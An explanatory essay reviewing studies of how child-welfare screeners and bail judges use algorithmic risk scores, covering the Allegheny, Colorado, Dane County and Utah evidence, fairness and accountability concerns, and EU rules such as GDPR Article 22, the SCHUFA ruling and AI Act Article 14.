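A risk model ranks one family above another, but a visit to the second family would prevent five times as much harm. A screener who chooses the second family is not disputing the model's prediction, and both the choice and the prediction may be right.

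Imai and colleagues divide defendants in bail cases into four groups: those who would be re-arrested with or without cash bail, those who would not be re-arrested either way, those for whom cash bail would prevent a new arrest, and those for whom it would cause one. A "triage score" would account for all four possibilities and for harms such as detaining someone who would have done nothing wrong. But nobody can observe what the same person would do both with and without cash bail. Imai and colleagues explain how to evaluate decisions this way but do not build a triage score for any real setting.

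### Screeners who saw the wrong scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began showing hotline screeners a score from 1 to 20 for each family, computed from administrative records by a model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Screeners needed a supervisor's approval to turn away families with the highest predicted risk of foster care. A technical fault made some scores wrong, often because database queries returned zeros. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used this fault to study whether screeners noticed wrong scores, which would have been unethical to test by deliberately showing them false ones.

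Their data covered 11,802 referrals. The screeners responded to the tool. The overall share of referrals investigated stayed at about 45%, but it rose from 58% to 71% among families in the highest-risk group. The screeners also resisted many of the wrong scores. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. When the tool wrongly displayed a warning that turning a family away required approval, they investigated 57% of the families, compared with 66% of all families with that warning.

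This is good evidence that the screeners didn't follow the scores blindly. However, De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't observe how much danger each child was in, so they measured errors against the score that the tool should have shown. The screeners could open the same administrative records that the tool used, so they may have recovered what a working tool would have told them. This makes them a useful safeguard against a fault, but it doesn't show that they can improve on the tool when it works.

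De-Arteaga and colleagues also looked at whether the agency offered services to the families it investigated. Among those with a displayed score of 11 to 15, it did so for more than half of the families whose score was too low and only 15% of the others. This supports the screeners' choices, but it covers only the families they chose to investigate, and the agency's own staff decided who needed services. The recalculated scores may also include information that staff added after a visit, so a family's score could have risen because someone investigated it. The researchers expect that such updates mattered much less than the fault.

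### Who gets investigated

Cheng and colleagues studied racial disparities at the same hotline. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats their calculations with corrected data from the county. It compares the screeners' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child the tool labelled high risk.

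| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The county knows whom it investigated, so missing outcomes don't affect the screeners' figures. The gap was about the same before and after the county adopted the tool, so the screeners kept the tool from widening the gap but didn't use it to narrow the gap.

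The comparison with the tool alone is not quite like for like, because the hypothetical policy would have investigated about 59% of these children, while the screeners investigated about 47%. But the gap between Black and white children would also have been larger than the screeners' if only the tool's strictest category had been investigated, since that category covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children. A cut-off that matched the screeners' overall rate would therefore probably have produced a wider gap than the screeners did.

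Whether a smaller gap is fairer depends on outcomes that nobody has measured properly. If Black families' records are longer because the county watched them more closely, the screeners were correcting an injustice. But if the children in those families were in more danger, perhaps because of poverty, fewer investigations could mean less protection for them.

The accuracy figures were much less stable. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the screeners for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the screeners for 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think their data can show which is more accurate. They also argue that it is unfair to score screeners on foster-care placements, since the screeners were trying to identify something else.

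### Checking decisions against hospital records

A better test needs an outcome that is recorded whether or not the county investigates. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records in a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers discussed each referral and decided whether to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted removal to foster care.

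The researchers then counted hospital visits across the state, including visits for injuries and for conditions that better care might have prevented. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer injury admissions. On an index that combined six types of visit, they did better by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had included the six types in their registered plan but not the index, which makes the index result less secure.

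This design deals with much of the missing-outcome problem. Hospitals treat children whether or not the county has investigated them, and random assignment means that the two groups would have fared about equally without the tool. The design can therefore show whether access to the tool helped, but not which individual decisions were correct. Hospital visits are still a proxy for harm, because a family that fears the county may avoid taking an injured child to hospital, and some neglect never leads to a visit.

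The teams investigated about 30% of referrals with or without the tool, and access to the score did not make them investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that the tool did change what they discussed. The score summarised a family's history, which seems to have left more time for the current allegation and for what had changed since the previous allegation. An evaluator looking only for agreement with the score might have missed this and concluded that the teams were ignoring the tool.

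Legal and practical constraints prevented the trial from including a group of children for whom the tool decided alone. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone, but this conclusion depends on statistical assumptions as well as the trial data.

### Bail judges and the defendants they detain

Bail decisions have a clearer target, at least in the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, where the law allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. But the researchers still couldn't see how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Depending on whether all of them are assumed to behave well, all badly, or something in between, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

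Their figure of 90% comes from comparing lenient and strict judges. The court assigned 37,855 cases to 62 judges almost at random, so each judge received a similar mix of defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 15% of those released, and judges who release 90% see it in 17%. Extending this trend to a 100% release rate suggests that 19% of the whole group would misbehave. The researchers did this at many different score cut-offs to estimate how the algorithm would have performed. The result depends on the trend staying linear, but some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the extrapolation was short.

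A randomised trial can avoid that assumption. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores with a recommendation for or against cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) first reported the trial. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues asked whether the PSA had made the judge's decisions more accurate.

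A judge makes a mistake by releasing someone who then misbehaves, or by requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved. Nobody can count the second type directly. But if $b$ is the share of defendants who would behave if released, the ones who received cash bail by mistake are $b$ minus those who were free and did behave. The share of mistaken decisions is therefore

$$\text{released and misbehaved} + b - \text{released and behaved}.$$

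Random assignment should make $b$ the same with and without the PSA, so it cancels when one group's mistakes are subtracted from the other's. For example, suppose a judge without the PSA releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 14 misbehave while 56 behave. The number of mistakes is then $b - 42$, with $b$ now counted per 100 defendants. With the PSA, the judge releases 72, and 13 misbehave while 59 behave, so the number of mistakes is $b - 46$. The PSA has prevented four mistakes, whatever $b$ is. The method requires the PSA to affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so defendants must not know whether the judge saw it.

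In the real trial, seeing the PSA raised the judge's agreement with its recommendations by about 5.6 percentage points but didn't change the judge's error rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues could only estimate a range for the PSA's error rate on its own. Even so, the PSA would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge on missed court dates and new violent crime, largely by requiring cash bail from people who would have behaved without it.

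This comparison differs from the one Angelova and colleagues made, which may explain why the findings seem to conflict. They made the algorithm release as many people as each judge did. In the Dane County cases where the judge did not see the PSA, the PSA recommended cash bail 36% of the time and the judge required it 25% of the time. A tool can rank defendants well and still make many mistakes if its cut-off is too strict. The Dane County trial also covered only one judge, as Grimon and Mills note, and Angelova and colleagues found large differences between judges.

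A second trial, in Utah, shows why raw re-arrest rates are hard to interpret. Imai and colleagues report that, among defendants for whom the PSA recommended release but whose judges did not see the recommendation, police later re-arrested 9.8% of those released and 14.0% of those given cash bail. The judges may have recognised the more dangerous defendants, or cash bail may have made some people more likely to offend, perhaps because they lost a job while in jail. These explanations have opposite implications for whether the judges should have followed the PSA.

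### What officials owe besides accuracy

For Ferrario and colleagues, an acceptable decision procedure must also meet constraints such as transparency, fairness, legal compliance and institutional accountability, even if better data eventually shows that the model is more accurate than the official. Officials have obligations to families and defendants that a correct prediction doesn't meet.

An official should be able to give reasons for a decision. A parent who hears that a teacher reported bruises on Monday can explain them or dispute the report, but a score of 17 alone gives the parent no specific claim to answer. In the Colorado trial, even the social workers received no explanation of why a particular score was high or low.

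The official should also listen to the person affected. This can improve accuracy, because people know things that their files leave out. The Colorado tool did not use the current allegation or the parents' side of it. But a person can reasonably want a hearing even when it is unlikely to change the result, since the decision may take away their child or their income.

It is harder to say whether humans or models treat families more equally. A model gives the same score to two families with identical records, while a human may be swayed by the previous case. But a model that depends heavily on past contact with the authorities will give higher scores to families the authorities watched more closely. Human discretion doesn't have to make treatment less equal. Angelova and colleagues found that the 10% of judges who were more accurate than the algorithm were also fairer.

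Officials may also treat people unequally by following a model selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in the Netherlands. In one experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. The pattern did not appear among 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had wrongly pursued parents over childcare benefits, had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. Because the experiments compared responses to the same advice about different groups, they could detect unequal treatment without knowing the correct answers, but they can't show whether following the advice would have been right.

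Finally, someone should have to answer for the decision, and that accountability affects how officials use advice. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows the recommendation risks less blame if the defendant reoffends. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Accountability made these judges more cautious about blame, but pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so there is little sign that they became better at choosing when to follow the algorithm.

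### Should the more accurate advisor decide?

Some decisions depend on whether the law permits or requires the state to act, which a forecast can't determine even if the model predicts better than a person. Grimon and Mills describe a child who has a high score because the family has a long history with the county. If the current allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect, the county should not investigate, even if the model is right that the child will later enter foster care. Conversely, the law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, however low the score.

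The same argument applies, less clearly, when officials have discretion. A parent might accept losing a benefit because of something she did, but object to losing it because people with similar records often commit fraud. She could say the office is penalising her for what other people did. On this view, the state should accept some additional errors to decide on grounds that concern her and that she can contest.

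But those additional errors also wrong the people they affect. If a model is right for 90% of 1,000 families and an official for 85%, giving the official the final say means 50 more wrong decisions. Some leave a child in danger and others send investigators to a family that did nothing wrong, and it would be little comfort to these families that a human made the mistake.

A human decision also doesn't guarantee a real hearing. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges generally decided before the bail hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and usually included no questions to the defendant. Utah judges made their first decision from paper files, with no hearing. In places like these, defenders of human judgement can't justify its errors by saying that the defendant gets a hearing.

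The case for leaving a decision to an official is therefore strongest when the decision legally depends on what a person did or is entitled to, and when the official actually hears the person and gives reasons. The case is weaker when a county is choosing which of several lawful visits to make first, because a family gains little from having a less accurate human set the order, as long as the family can still challenge what the county does next.

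### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions when a contract needs such a decision, when the person explicitly consents, and when EU or national law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards. A public authority would usually need the exception for decisions authorised by law.

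An authority can't safely avoid the article just by having someone approve each result. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned private credit, but similar reasoning could apply to a benefits office whose staff almost always follow a score. The Court didn't set a percentage for how often a score must be followed to meet this test. The reliance rate in disagreement cases would be better evidence of strong reliance than the overall agreement rate.

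Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further for systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits, though the Act doesn't list child-protection screening by name. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. The article has no matching clause about rejecting good advice, although the bail study by Angelova and colleagues suggests that doing so can be just as harmful.

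These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as benefits decisions, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate, the new date is 2 August 2028.
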